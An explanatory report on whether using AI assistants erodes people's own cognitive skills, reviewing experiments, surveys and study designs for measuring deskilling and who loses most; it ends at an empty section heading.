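# Does AI assistance erode human cognitive skills, and who would lose most?

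## What it means to lose a skill to AI

AI deskilling happens when people who hand mental work to AI systems become less able to do that work themselves, or never learn to do it. This possibility drew wide attention after the 2022 release of ChatGPT, a chatbot that learned from enormous amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Such systems now draft essays, solve algebra problems and suggest diagnoses. People often produce better work with them than they would alone, but that improvement doesn't show whether their own abilities have grown or declined.

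The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, traces the worry about losing skills to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which a king rejects the gift of writing because it will make people forgetful. He was partly right, since bards in oral cultures memorized whole epics and most literate people cannot. Calculators and autopilots later raised the same fear. The argument about AI combines four claims: AI takes over effort, effort builds and maintains skill, the skill therefore weakens, and some people are harmed more than others. Any of these claims could be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence and terms.

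### Performance with and without AI

Suppose Maya has written summaries of technical reports for ten years and Tom started this winter. An examiner marks a summary from each of them out of 100 in January, before either has used AI, again in April, while both work with a chatbot, and again in July, when the examiner takes the chatbot away for that test. The last column gives the average July mark of similar people who worked without AI during those months. All the numbers are invented.

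| | January, no AI | April, with AI | July, no AI | Similar people who never used AI, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, experienced | 70 | 88 | 63 | 71 |
| Tom, beginner | 30 | 85 | 40 | 55 |

The April scores measure *assisted performance*, which is how well a person does a task while AI is available. The January and July scores measure *unassisted performance*, which is how well the same person does such a task without AI. Unassisted performance is the usual measure of skill. A test taken without AI after a period of working with it, like the one in July, is a *withdrawal test*.

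Maya's own score has fallen by 7 points. Tom's has risen by 10, which would look like a success to anyone who compared only his January and July scores. But beginners like him who did all the writing themselves reached 55, so he is 15 points below where he would probably have been. Neither loss is visible in the April scores, where Tom looks almost as good as Maya.

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of research on how people learn movements and words. It defines learning as a relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. The two can move in opposite directions, and the practice conditions that produce the most errors often produce the most learning. *Distinguishing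 performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who crams the night before a test, does well, and later cannot recall or apply the material. So even a test taken without AI can mislead if it comes minutes after the lesson. A test weeks later, or one with unfamiliar problems, is better evidence of learning.

A poor July score may also have causes other than lost skill. People who have just lost a tool may try less hard or need time to adjust, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human capability. And if people never lose access to the chatbot, the July score may matter less than the April one. Whether it does depends partly on wages and breakdowns, so answering that question requires economic evidence.

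### Skill loss, failure to learn, and skills worth dropping

Maya experienced *skill loss*, a fall in the unassisted performance of someone who once had the skill. Tom's case is a *failure to learn*. He never acquired the skill, or acquired it less well, because AI did the work he would have practiced on. In this report, *deskilling* means either of these when it occurs across a group or an occupation.

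Other writers, especially in medicine, define these terms differently. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, follows an article by Ke and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* and reserves "deskilling" for experienced clinicians who lose skills they had. Trainees who never develop the skill undergo "never-skilling", which the literature review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* calls "upskilling inhibition". Quinn also describes "mis-skilling", in which a trainee learns a faulty pattern of reasoning from faulty AI output and repeats it unaided. That trainee would score low on a withdrawal test, but an examiner would have to look at which mistakes the trainee made to tell mis-skilling from ignorance.

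"Deskilling" is also ambiguous because it can describe a change in a job or in a person. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) first describes it as lowering the level of skill a task requires, then discusses the erosion of doctors' own reasoning, which is a different thing. Appiah retells the sociologist Richard Sennett's account of a Boston bakery where, in the 1970s, the bakers judged the bread by nose and eye. By the 1990s, their successors were tapping icons on a screen. The job needed much less skill, but the new workers had not necessarily lost any, since many had never been bakers.

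Some skills are worth dropping. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, repeats Ke and colleagues' example of surgeons who trained after laparoscopy (keyhole surgery with a camera) became common. They never learned to operate without it and do not need to. Appiah considers most deskilling similarly benign, citing Morse code and long division on paper as skills few people miss. But he worries about what he calls erosive deskilling, a loss with no compensating gain, as when a pilot who has watched an autopilot for thousands of hours freezes when it fails. He worries more about losing judgment, imagination and empathy, which he regards as part of being human.

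There is no agreed rule for deciding which skills people should keep. The philosophy abstract *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) proposes that people should avoid deskilling in a class of "fundamental skills", an idea it develops from debates about the aims of education. On this view, using a pocket calculator is fine, but relying on a language model to choose whom to date or to write an academic essay for the first time is not. The words "for the first time" matter because a professor who hands over a fortieth essay has already had the practice.

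Test scores look the same whether someone has deliberately dropped a skill or lost it. The difference is whether the person, or the profession, chose to give up the skill knowing the consequences. Testing people after taking the AI away cannot measure that, so a fall in scores does not by itself establish harm.

### Offloading, outsourcing and guided use

*Cognitive offloading* means using something outside the head to reduce mental work. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard definition, by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, is broad enough to include counting on one's fingers, tilting one's head to read a crooked sign, and writing a note. Most offloading helps people. External reminders can cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more in experimental tasks, according to research summarised in *Metacognitive training facilitates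 optimal cognitive offloading*. So offloading work to AI is not in itself evidence of harm.

AI widens the range of what people can offload. A notebook holds facts and a calculator does sums, but a chatbot can also analyse, generate ideas and recommend a decision. Risko told TIME (2026) that offloading is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

People who use AI vary widely in how much of the work they still do themselves. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student with a mathematics problem, who might have AI submit the answer, have it solve the problem and then check the solution, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a suggestion about how to begin. Handing in the AI's answer is *outsourcing*, in which AI produces the answer or text and the user skips the work. Asking for a suggestion is *guided use*,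 in which AI supplies hints, explanations or feedback while the user still does the work. The cases in between are harder to classify, because a student who carefully checks a finished solution has practised checking but not solving.

Other sources make roughly the same distinction in different terms. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, contrast "augmentation", where students use AI as a tutor, with "automation", where AI writes for them. *Outsourcing cognition* distinguishes assistive from substitutive offloading. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares school systems, warns in its education outlook (2026) that outsourcing improves students' work without real learning gains, but says AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use.

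Riva and colleagues draw the most useful distinction for the question of skill, between offloading a task and offloading the practice that builds a skill. The same request to AI can be either one, depending on who makes it. An accountant who has AI write a covering letter loses little of the skill their job requires, but a fourteen-year-old who has AI write every essay loses the practice that the teacher set the essays to provide.

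### Learned skills and basic abilities

Psychologists distinguish skills from basic abilities, but headlines about AI and the mind tend to confuse the two. Skills, as Cash and colleagues use the word, are learned behaviours that rest on relevant knowledge and serve a particular kind of task, such as algebra, essay writing, reading a medical scan or flying an aeroplane. Basic abilities are general capacities that people use in almost any task, such as selective attention and working memory, which is holding a few things in mind and working on them.

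Practice builds skills, so skills plausibly suffer when practice stops. This inference is much weaker for basic abilities such as working memory and attention, because they are hard to change in either direction. People who train on memory or attention exercises get better at those exercises and at little else, which suggests that the underlying capacity barely improves. If months of deliberate training do so little to raise working memory, a few months of asking a chatbot for help seem unlikely to lower it much.

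That is an argument by analogy, and Cash and colleagues acknowledge a gap in it. Schooling, which lasts for years and happens in childhood, does seem to be associated with modest changes in basic abilities. Nobody yet knows what effects heavy offloading throughout childhood has.

A claim about learned skills therefore does not carry over to basic capacities, or the reverse. If students who used AI do worse on an algebra test, they have learned less algebra, but the result is not evidence that their memory or attention has declined. Appiah describes erosive deskilling as an atrophy of "basic cognitive or perceptual capacities", but his own example, the pilot who cannot take over from the autopilot, concerns a learned skill. Reasoning is harder to classify because a critical-thinking test probably measures a mixture of general ability, knowledge and trained habits such as looking for a counterexample.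 A low score does not show which of them is weak.

### How researchers size an effect

One study marks essays out of 20, another counts solved problems, and a third counts the polyps that doctors find. To compare them, researchers convert differences into *standard deviations* (SD). The SD is the usual spread of scores in a group. If a class averages 60 on a test with an SD of 10, and the scores follow the common bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of the class scored between 50 and 70. The size of an effect is then

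(average score with AI − average score without AI) ÷ SD.

In that class, a loss of 2 points is 0.2 SD, which would move a student from the middle to about the 42nd percentile, meaning that about 42 per cent of the original class would now score lower. A loss of 5 points is 0.5 SD and would move the student to about the 31st percentile. A weakness of measuring losses in SDs is that the result depends on who is in the group. In a selective school where the SD is only 5 points, the same 5-point loss is a full SD.

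A large effect in a study of AI and learning doesn't necessarily mean that students gained skill. Yan and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) of 69 studies on ChatGPT and "student learning". The pooled effect was about 0.7 SD, enough to lift an average student above roughly three-quarters of the class. Yan and colleagues think this figure probably reflects success on the task at hand, which would make it mostly a measure of how well students perform with AI assistance.

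How the groups were formed also matters. If heavy users of AI score poorly on a reasoning test, AI may have weakened their reasoning, or people who already found reasoning hard may have turned to AI. A *randomised experiment* removes this ambiguity by assigning the tool by chance. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in motivation, talent and anything nobody thought to measure, so a reliable difference at the end comes from the tool.

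Randomisation supports causal claims only about what was randomly assigned. Contractor and Reyes randomised access to AI, but the students then chose whether to use it as a tutor or as a ghostwriter. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of access, but weaker evidence that ghostwriting caused the poorer retention among students who chose it, since those students may have cared less about the topic to begin with. An hour-long experiment also cannot show the effects of a year of use. And an average effect of zero is compatible with half the group gaining and half losing, which matters greatly for working out who loses most.

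### Who loses, and what the loss costs

"Who would lose most?" contains three questions, and evidence on one of them is easily mistaken for evidence on another.

- Who uses AI, and do they use it for guidance or for outsourcing?
- How far does unassisted performance fall, on average, among those who use it? This is the *loss per user*.
- What does a given loss cost the person, in grades, wages or safety?

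Which group loses most depends on what is measured. Suppose 80 of every 100 people in a well-off group use AI and lose 2 points each, while 40 of every 100 in a poorer group use it and lose 5 points each. A survey of AI use would suggest that the well-off group is more at risk, but a study of users alone would find that the poorer group's loss is more than twice as large. Averaged over everyone in each group, including non-users, the losses are nearly equal, at 1.6 and 2.0 points. The same loss can also do more harm to some people than to others. A family that can pay for a tutor can repair a loss that another family has to live with, but a highly paid specialist may lose more income for each point.

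*Advantaged* and *disadvantaged* here mean higher or lower in family income, education or occupation. Prior test scores are a separate measure because they often don't match family background. Many children from poor families do well at school, for example, so help aimed at low scorers would miss them. A research review by Microsoft (2025) reports that AI entrenches the weakest students' existing results in some settings, and that it can worsen inequities for economically marginalised students.

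Here too, performance with AI needs to be separated from performance without it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether AI narrowed the gaps between people. Gaps narrowed where the AI supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliable for the task. Gaps widened, or people did worse, where users had to judge which output to accept. But most of the narrowing was in work that people did with AI available, such as customer support, sales and professional writing. Tom and Maya were 3 points apart in April and 23 apart in July.

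Losing a skill is a different social problem when everyone loses it than when only some groups do. If every applicant for a job scores 5 points lower on writing, their ranking stays the same and the same person is hired. Nobody in particular has a grievance, and the decline is hard to notice without an unaffected group for comparison. The danger is that society will be less able to respond when its systems fail or need correcting. Riva and colleagues describe a formal model in which accurate AI advice discourages learning enough to erode the general knowledge that everyone relies on, though this is so far only a theoretical possibility. A partial remedy is to make sure some people keep the skill. Appiah notes that the US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation in case satellite positioning fails, and a fleet needs only a few sailors who are good at it.

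When a loss of skill falls mainly on one group, society as a whole might barely be affected, since others can still do the work. But the people in that group fall behind others competing for university places and jobs. They need targeted support to regain their own skills, because having a few experts elsewhere, such as skilled navigators, doesn't help them.

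## What happens to effort when AI supplies the answer

People use AI largely to save effort, so they naturally try less hard while they have it. More worryingly, they may also try less hard afterwards. Suppose someone is working through a page of fractions with a chatbot open. They paste in a problem and get the answer in seconds, without attempting it themselves. After a few rounds, they come to expect a fraction problem to take seconds, and two minutes with a pencil feels slow. When they no longer have the chatbot, they give up on problems they would otherwise have finished.

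Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, propose roughly this sequence. They compare the shift in expectations to how people get used to good fortune and stop noticing it. The process could reinforce itself, because every answer taken makes unaided work feel harder and the next request more tempting. They also suggest that people who never struggle through a problem alone don't find out what they are capable of, and so have less reason to keep going when they get stuck.

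Any step could fail. People might try the problem first and use AI only to check their answer, or ten minutes of easy work might leave them fresher for what follows.

### Fractions with GPT-5 in the sidebar

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 and building up to problems with three steps. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 model in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right number. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same three final problems unaided.

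Participants could skip any problem. They earned a flat $2.60 with no penalty for wrong answers, so they had nothing to lose by guessing. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

With GPT-5 available, people solved more problems and skipped fewer. After losing access, they solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent in a control group that had worked alone throughout. They also skipped nearly twice as many problems as the control group.

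But that comparison is unfair to the AI group. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 controls, many of them presumably bad at fractions, but only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group, because people who were just as bad at fractions could pass by copying GPT-5. Under the most extreme correction, in which everyone dropped is given a zero on the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55 per cent. The true gap is probably between zero and 17 points, but we can't tell from Experiment 1 where in that range it falls.

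Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and designed Experiment 2 to remove it. They gave 667 new people three easy problems before any AI appeared, and dropped those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. They lost about 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the controls. They also gave the controls a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems, and removed it when they removed the AI, so that losing a sidebar could not explain the result. The gap shrank to 6 points, or 0.20 SD. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifty. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

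Experiment 3 tested reading comprehension. Its 201 participants read pairs of short passages in the style of the SAT, an American college admissions test. In one pair, the first writer argues that esports are not really sports, the second argues that they are, and the reader has to choose how the second would reply to the first. Each participant answered five such questions, either with GPT-5 or without it, and then three more unaided.

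| | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Gap | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 0.45 SD | 20% / 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 0.20 SD | 10% / 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 0.42 SD | 8% / 1% |

Experiment 2 deserves the most weight because it is the largest and has the better screening. Its results indicate that briefly using an AI that gives answers causes a small drop in unassisted performance. The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Skipping rose clearly in Experiment 1, which excluded participants unevenly across groups, and in Experiment 3, where the result rests on roughly 20 skipped questions in the AI group against two or three in the control group. The researchers counted some of these as skips because people answered in under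 five seconds, too fast to have read the passages.

Even in Experiment 2, the two groups read different instructions, a flaw that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. The instructions "highly encourage" the controls to use pen and paper and to take their time. They instead tell the AI group to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. People who are already working carefully with pen and paper will probably do better on a two-step fraction problem, so some of the 6 points may come from the instructions.

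### Taking answers and taking hints

At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mostly used the assistant. The last column below compares each group's score on the final problems with its score on the three easy ones at the start.

| | Share of AI group | Solved | Skipped | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly took answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
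| Took hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Did not use the AI | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | n/a | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

These figures can't establish that outsourcing does the damage and guided use is safe, though that may well be true, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who ignored it worked through the fractions alone, much as the controls did, yet scored 12 points higher. An assistant they never used can hardly have taught them anything, so they were most likely better at fractions to begin with, or keener. All four groups scored about the same on the easy problems at the start, but three one-step problems are too few and too simple to separate the competent from the very good. Hidden differences of the same size could account for the low scores of the people who took answers.

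The random assignment does allow a rough estimate of the effect of taking answers. Access to GPT-5 lowered the AI group's average by 6 points. If it had no effect on people who took hints or ignored it, the 61 per cent who took answers lost about 10 points each on average. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption. A sounder test would assign some people to an AI that gives only hints and others to one that gives answers, much as Bastani and colleagues did with high-school mathematics students.

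### Lost skill, missed practice or lost motivation

Ten minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make an adult forget how to multiply fractions. Liu and colleagues point out that the people who took answers scored lower at the end than at the start. That drop may not reflect lost skill, because the starting problems each needed one step and two of the three final problems needed more. People whose skill had not changed would probably score lower on the harder test.

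The controls' steady performance needs explaining, because they had just practised on 11 problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three final problems had also appeared, unchanged, in the practice set. The simplest reading is that the controls improved a little and the people who copied answers did not. That would be a small failure to learn rather than a loss of skill, as Cash and colleagues would expect when people let AI do their practice.

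Lost motivation could explain part of the gap too. Participants earned a flat $3.40 however many problems they got right, and those who had spent ten minutes copying answers had little reason to start working hard for the last three problems. In Experiment 2, for every 100 final problems, the AI group skipped about 3 more than the controls and got about 3 more wrong. Skipping therefore accounts for about half the gap, and careless attempts may account for some of the rest. People may try much harder when a client is waiting, so the gap could be smaller outside the laboratory.

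Some fairly easy changes to the design would help separate these explanations. Paying for correct final answers would show how much of the gap is due to motivation. A third group could spend the practice period on a task that involves neither fractions nor AI. If they scored as badly as the AI group, GPT-5 did no harm beyond taking up practice time. Testing people again the next day would show whether the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, and say it is unknown whether the loss persists for hours or days.

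The middle step of the proposed sequence, in which people come to expect the next answer to be just as easy, is also a guess. Liu and colleagues recorded answers and skips, but to test this step directly they would have had to ask people, before and after using the AI, how long they expected a problem to take.

### Accepting answers that are wrong

GPT-5 gave Liu's participants correct answers, so copying those answers did not hurt their performance until they lost access to the AI. Other researchers have deliberately given people an AI that makes mistakes, which better tests whether they still think about the answers they receive.

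Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, people working alone got about 46 per cent right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 31 per cent when it was not. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

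Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that people who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the harm, because people working alone missed more than half of these puzzles, and many who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would have made a mistake anyway. The 15-point fall in accuracy is a better measure.

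Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still recognise the limits of their knowledge when they can ask an AI. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives, and always let them decline to answer. They chose an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of the questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6 per cent. In a later experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised people's average confidence rating from 30 to 76.

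Money helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues offered some people 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. They neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. These people consulted the AI slightly less, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of correct answers rose from 10 to 17 per cent, but they still hardly ever declined. People declined more often in another experiment, where the researchers reminded them of the stakes before every question, but still only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent among people who faced the same stakes without AI. The AI's advice also swayed people who hadn't asked for it. When it appeared on the screen automatically, as AI summaries now do in search results, and no money was at stake, people declined 1 per cent of the questions.

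Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That seems too quick, since the participants had no obvious way of knowing that this AI was bad at film trivia, and the stronger models the researchers tried often got most of the questions right. It is reasonable to trust a kind of source that has usually been reliable, at least until something looks odd. Still, these people consulted the AI on nearly every question and rarely seem to have doubted its answers, which supports the claim that they don't try to answer for themselves. The effect of the payments also supports the idea that some of the missing effort is a matter of motivation and returns when money is at stake.

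Neither team retested people without the AI, so their results are evidence that people stop thinking about a question when an answer is available, but not that they become worse at thinking.

One study covered by TIME and other outlets can't be used as evidence for now. In April 2026, Sarah Baldeo published results on AI reliance and confidence among 1,923 adults. The journal is investigating the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*, after psychologists at the University of Bern argued that some of the results appear mathematically impossible. Baldeo has answered some of the criticisms and says she makes no claim of cognitive decline in the paper.

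### What workers report about their own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary work than the experiments with fractions and film trivia, but it relies on self-reports. Researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI in their jobs at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it.

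The workers said they had thought critically in about 59 per cent of the examples, mostly by refining their requests and checking the results. They usually found the thinking easier with AI. They reported less effort in 79 per cent of the examples where understanding and organising ideas was relevant, but in only 55 per cent of those where evaluating the quality of the work was. This fits the researchers' view that AI shifts effort from producing work to checking it.

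People were less likely to report thinking critically about a task when they were more confident that AI could do it. Lee and colleagues asked people to rate that confidence from 1 to 5, and each extra point went with roughly half the odds of reporting any critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task went with about 30 per cent higher odds. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for these task-by-task ratings.

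Some of this is probably sensible. Someone who has seen AI make a hundred paragraphs sound more professional may be right not to scrutinise the next one. Other workers described pressure, including a sales representative with a daily quota who said there was little time to ponder what the AI produced. Lee and colleagues worry that people who think hard only when the stakes are high will be out of practice when they need to do it. This argument, which they take from Lisanne Bainbridge's work on industrial automation, is plausible, but their survey did not test it, because they questioned each person only once and did not measure skill. They also warn that "less effort" might mean that the AI supported people's thinking rather than replaced it.

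Press coverage blurred this. An article on the technology site Futurism, *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025), quotes a passage about workers left "atrophied and unprepared". The passage comes from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues restate Bainbridge's argument, not from their results.

In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores. He attributes much of the difference to cognitive offloading. The youngest participants, aged 17 to 25, used AI the most and scored the lowest.

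This finding deserves little weight, for several reasons. Gerlich's questionnaire had only 23 questions to cover age, education, occupation, AI use and critical thinking. The Halpern test, from which he took some items, has 50 questions on critical thinking alone. Most of his questions asked people how often they did something or how far they agreed with a statement, so the scores partly reflect how people see themselves. He recruited through social media, and nearly half of his sample had doctorates.

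UMPI's *Highly-Cited "AI Erodes Critical Thinking" Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, a note from the teaching centre of a university in Maine, passes on similar criticisms by a blogger, N. Pookins, who adds that many questions meant to measure different things are nearly the same. Gerlich's figures support that last point. One of his tables shows a correlation of 0.89 between AI use and offloading, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. If the two sets of questions measure almost the same habit, offloading can't do much to explain the effect of AI use. Pookins also suspects that AI wrote the paper, but the problems with the measures would be just as serious if it did not.

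Gerlich's figures are also inconsistent. He gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. In a *Correction* (2025), he replaced a table that the journal had printed twice by mistake and stated that his conclusions were unaffected. But in the corrected paper, the main figures for how education relates to critical thinking are still the same as those for how it relates to "deep thinking activities", supposedly a separate measure.

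Even with better measures, Gerlich's study could not have shown the direction of cause, because he surveyed everyone at a single point in time. He had no scores from before his participants started using AI, so there is no way to tell whether their critical thinking had declined or had always been weaker. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) cite Gerlich among the early studies that they think do not establish a decline that lasts after AI help is removed.

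## How skill loss can be measured over months and years

To find out whether a year of using AI has made someone worse at their work, a researcher has to compare the person's score today on a test taken without AI with the score they would have had if they had never used AI. Nobody can observe the second score, so every study has to estimate it from other people, from the same person's past, or from tasks that AI can't do.

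Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the difference exactly. Their "skilling effect" at a given moment is

(average score without AI now, after having it until now) − (average score now, never having had it).

A negative value means deskilling. For the two invented writers, it is 63 − 71 = −8 for Maya and 40 − 55 = −15 for Tom. Researchers have seldom tried to estimate anything like this value. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, and only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they get used to the tool.

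### Surveys and tests without AI

A one-off survey, such as Gerlich's, is the weakest design. It can show whether AI users score lower than other people, but not whether their scores have fallen. Its record of who uses AI may also be wrong. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, some participants' reports of their own AI use did not match the usage logs.

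A withdrawal test, which measures how people perform once the AI is taken away, gives stronger evidence, especially if researchers assign the AI at random, as Liu and colleagues did. But their experiments lasted minutes, and withdrawal tests after months of real work often lack a comparison group. In one study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that other changes over the same period could explain the fall.

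Some researchers also delay the test. Contractor and Reyes tested students immediately after they had worked with AI and again a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment with a surprise test after 45 days. A delayed test shows whether a loss lasts, but not whether it would grow with another year of use.

To measure skill loss over months and years, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly. Each person's later scores are then compared with their own earlier ones, so stable differences between people, such as talent, matter much less. The tests have to exclude AI or at least keep it constant, as *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) argues, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether the person or the model has improved. AI models have improved so quickly that a person's assisted scores could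 rise for years while their own skill declined.

Repeated testing also needs a comparison group, as Tom's case showed, because beginners get better anyway and almost anyone improves at a test they have taken four times.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that no pupil in a school has used AI at the start of the year, and that some take it up soon afterwards. Everyone sits a supervised maths exam, without AI, at the beginning and end of the year. These are invented average scores:

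| | Start of year | End of year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who took up AI | 62 | 60 | −2 |
| Pupils who did not | 58 | 61 | +3 |

At the end of the year the AI users are only 1 point behind, and their own average has fallen by only 2. Both figures understate the loss. The first ignores the 4-point lead that the AI users started with, and the second ignores the 3 points that other pupils gained. Difference-in-differences corrects for both by subtracting one change from the other:

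(60 − 62) − (61 − 58) = −5.

The calculation assumes that the AI users would also have gained 3 points without AI and reached 65. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The groups can start with different scores, but their scores would have to change by the same amount if neither had AI.

Researchers cannot directly check whether the groups they compare would have moved together without AI, so they usually check whether the groups did so in earlier years. This is weaker reassurance than it seems. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated that their checks had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a drift of 0.013 grade points a term between the two kinds of course they compared. That drift would have created a false effect of 0.12 points, larger than either of their main estimates.

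With AI, the assumption is doubtful because people choose when to start. A pupil who falls behind in October and turns to a chatbot in November would probably have done badly in the summer exam anyway, but the calculation would still count the poor result as an effect of the chatbot. If keen pupils start using AI first, their extra progress can hide a real loss. Researchers also often have to rely on pupils' memories of when they started. If a pupil reports starting in March but began in November, four months of AI use count as "before", which can make a loss look smaller than it was.

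Researchers can compare tasks instead of people, which avoids having to know who adopted AI and when. If pupils' supervised scores fall on the kinds of problem a chatbot solves easily but hold steady on the kinds it can't solve, AI is a more likely cause than a general decline in schooling. Fan cites a study of this kind that used 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. The comparison would miss harm that spreads to every task, such as AI making pupils give up sooner on everything, because both sets of scores would fall.

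### Outages, bans and random assignment

A service outage takes AI away at a time its users didn't choose. During outages at one customer-support firm, agents kept part of the productivity they had gained with AI. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, calls this evidence suggestive, since it comes from one firm and one kind of work. Outages also tend to be short, so they show how people cope that day but not how quickly they could recover.

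Bans last longer than outages but are harder to interpret, because a school may ban chatbots when its results are already falling, and pupils can still use them at home. In both cases, a drop in performance from one day to the next combines the effect of losing the tool with any loss of skill. Separating the two requires a comparison with similar people who never had AI.

The strongest design randomly assigns people access to AI and runs long enough for skill loss to build up. Such experiments are feasible. Riva and colleagues describe one in which 133 patent lawyers took part for three months and later did a task without AI. Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version in which some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, some start at staggered dates, and others stop at staggered dates. A trial with five periods needs ten schedules. In each period after the first, researchers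 compare people who have just lost the tool with those who have not yet had it, to measure how the tool's effect on skill develops.

Splitting people among so many schedules gives a less precise answer to the simpler question of whether the tool helps. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, but commercial chatbots change often.

A bigger obstacle is finding people who will go without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. From August 2025, 57 experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't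 want to do unaided. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned without AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. It concluded that its results were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI and probably understated the speed-up. METR was measuring speed, but refusals would distort a study of skill too, because the people most reluctant to work without AI may have lost the most skill.

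People who avoid AI by choice are also becoming too rare to serve as a comparison group. In *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026) report survey results from an Israeli university showing that 100 per cent of students had adopted AI by the autumn of 2024. Any people who still abstain are probably unusual in other ways.

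Researchers can avoid some of this by randomising how much AI people use. In the logic-puzzle experiment, researchers randomly assigned people cheap or expensive help from the AI, and those with cheap help asked for more of it. This made part of the difference in use random without requiring anyone to give up AI.

### Why university grades are a poor measure of skill

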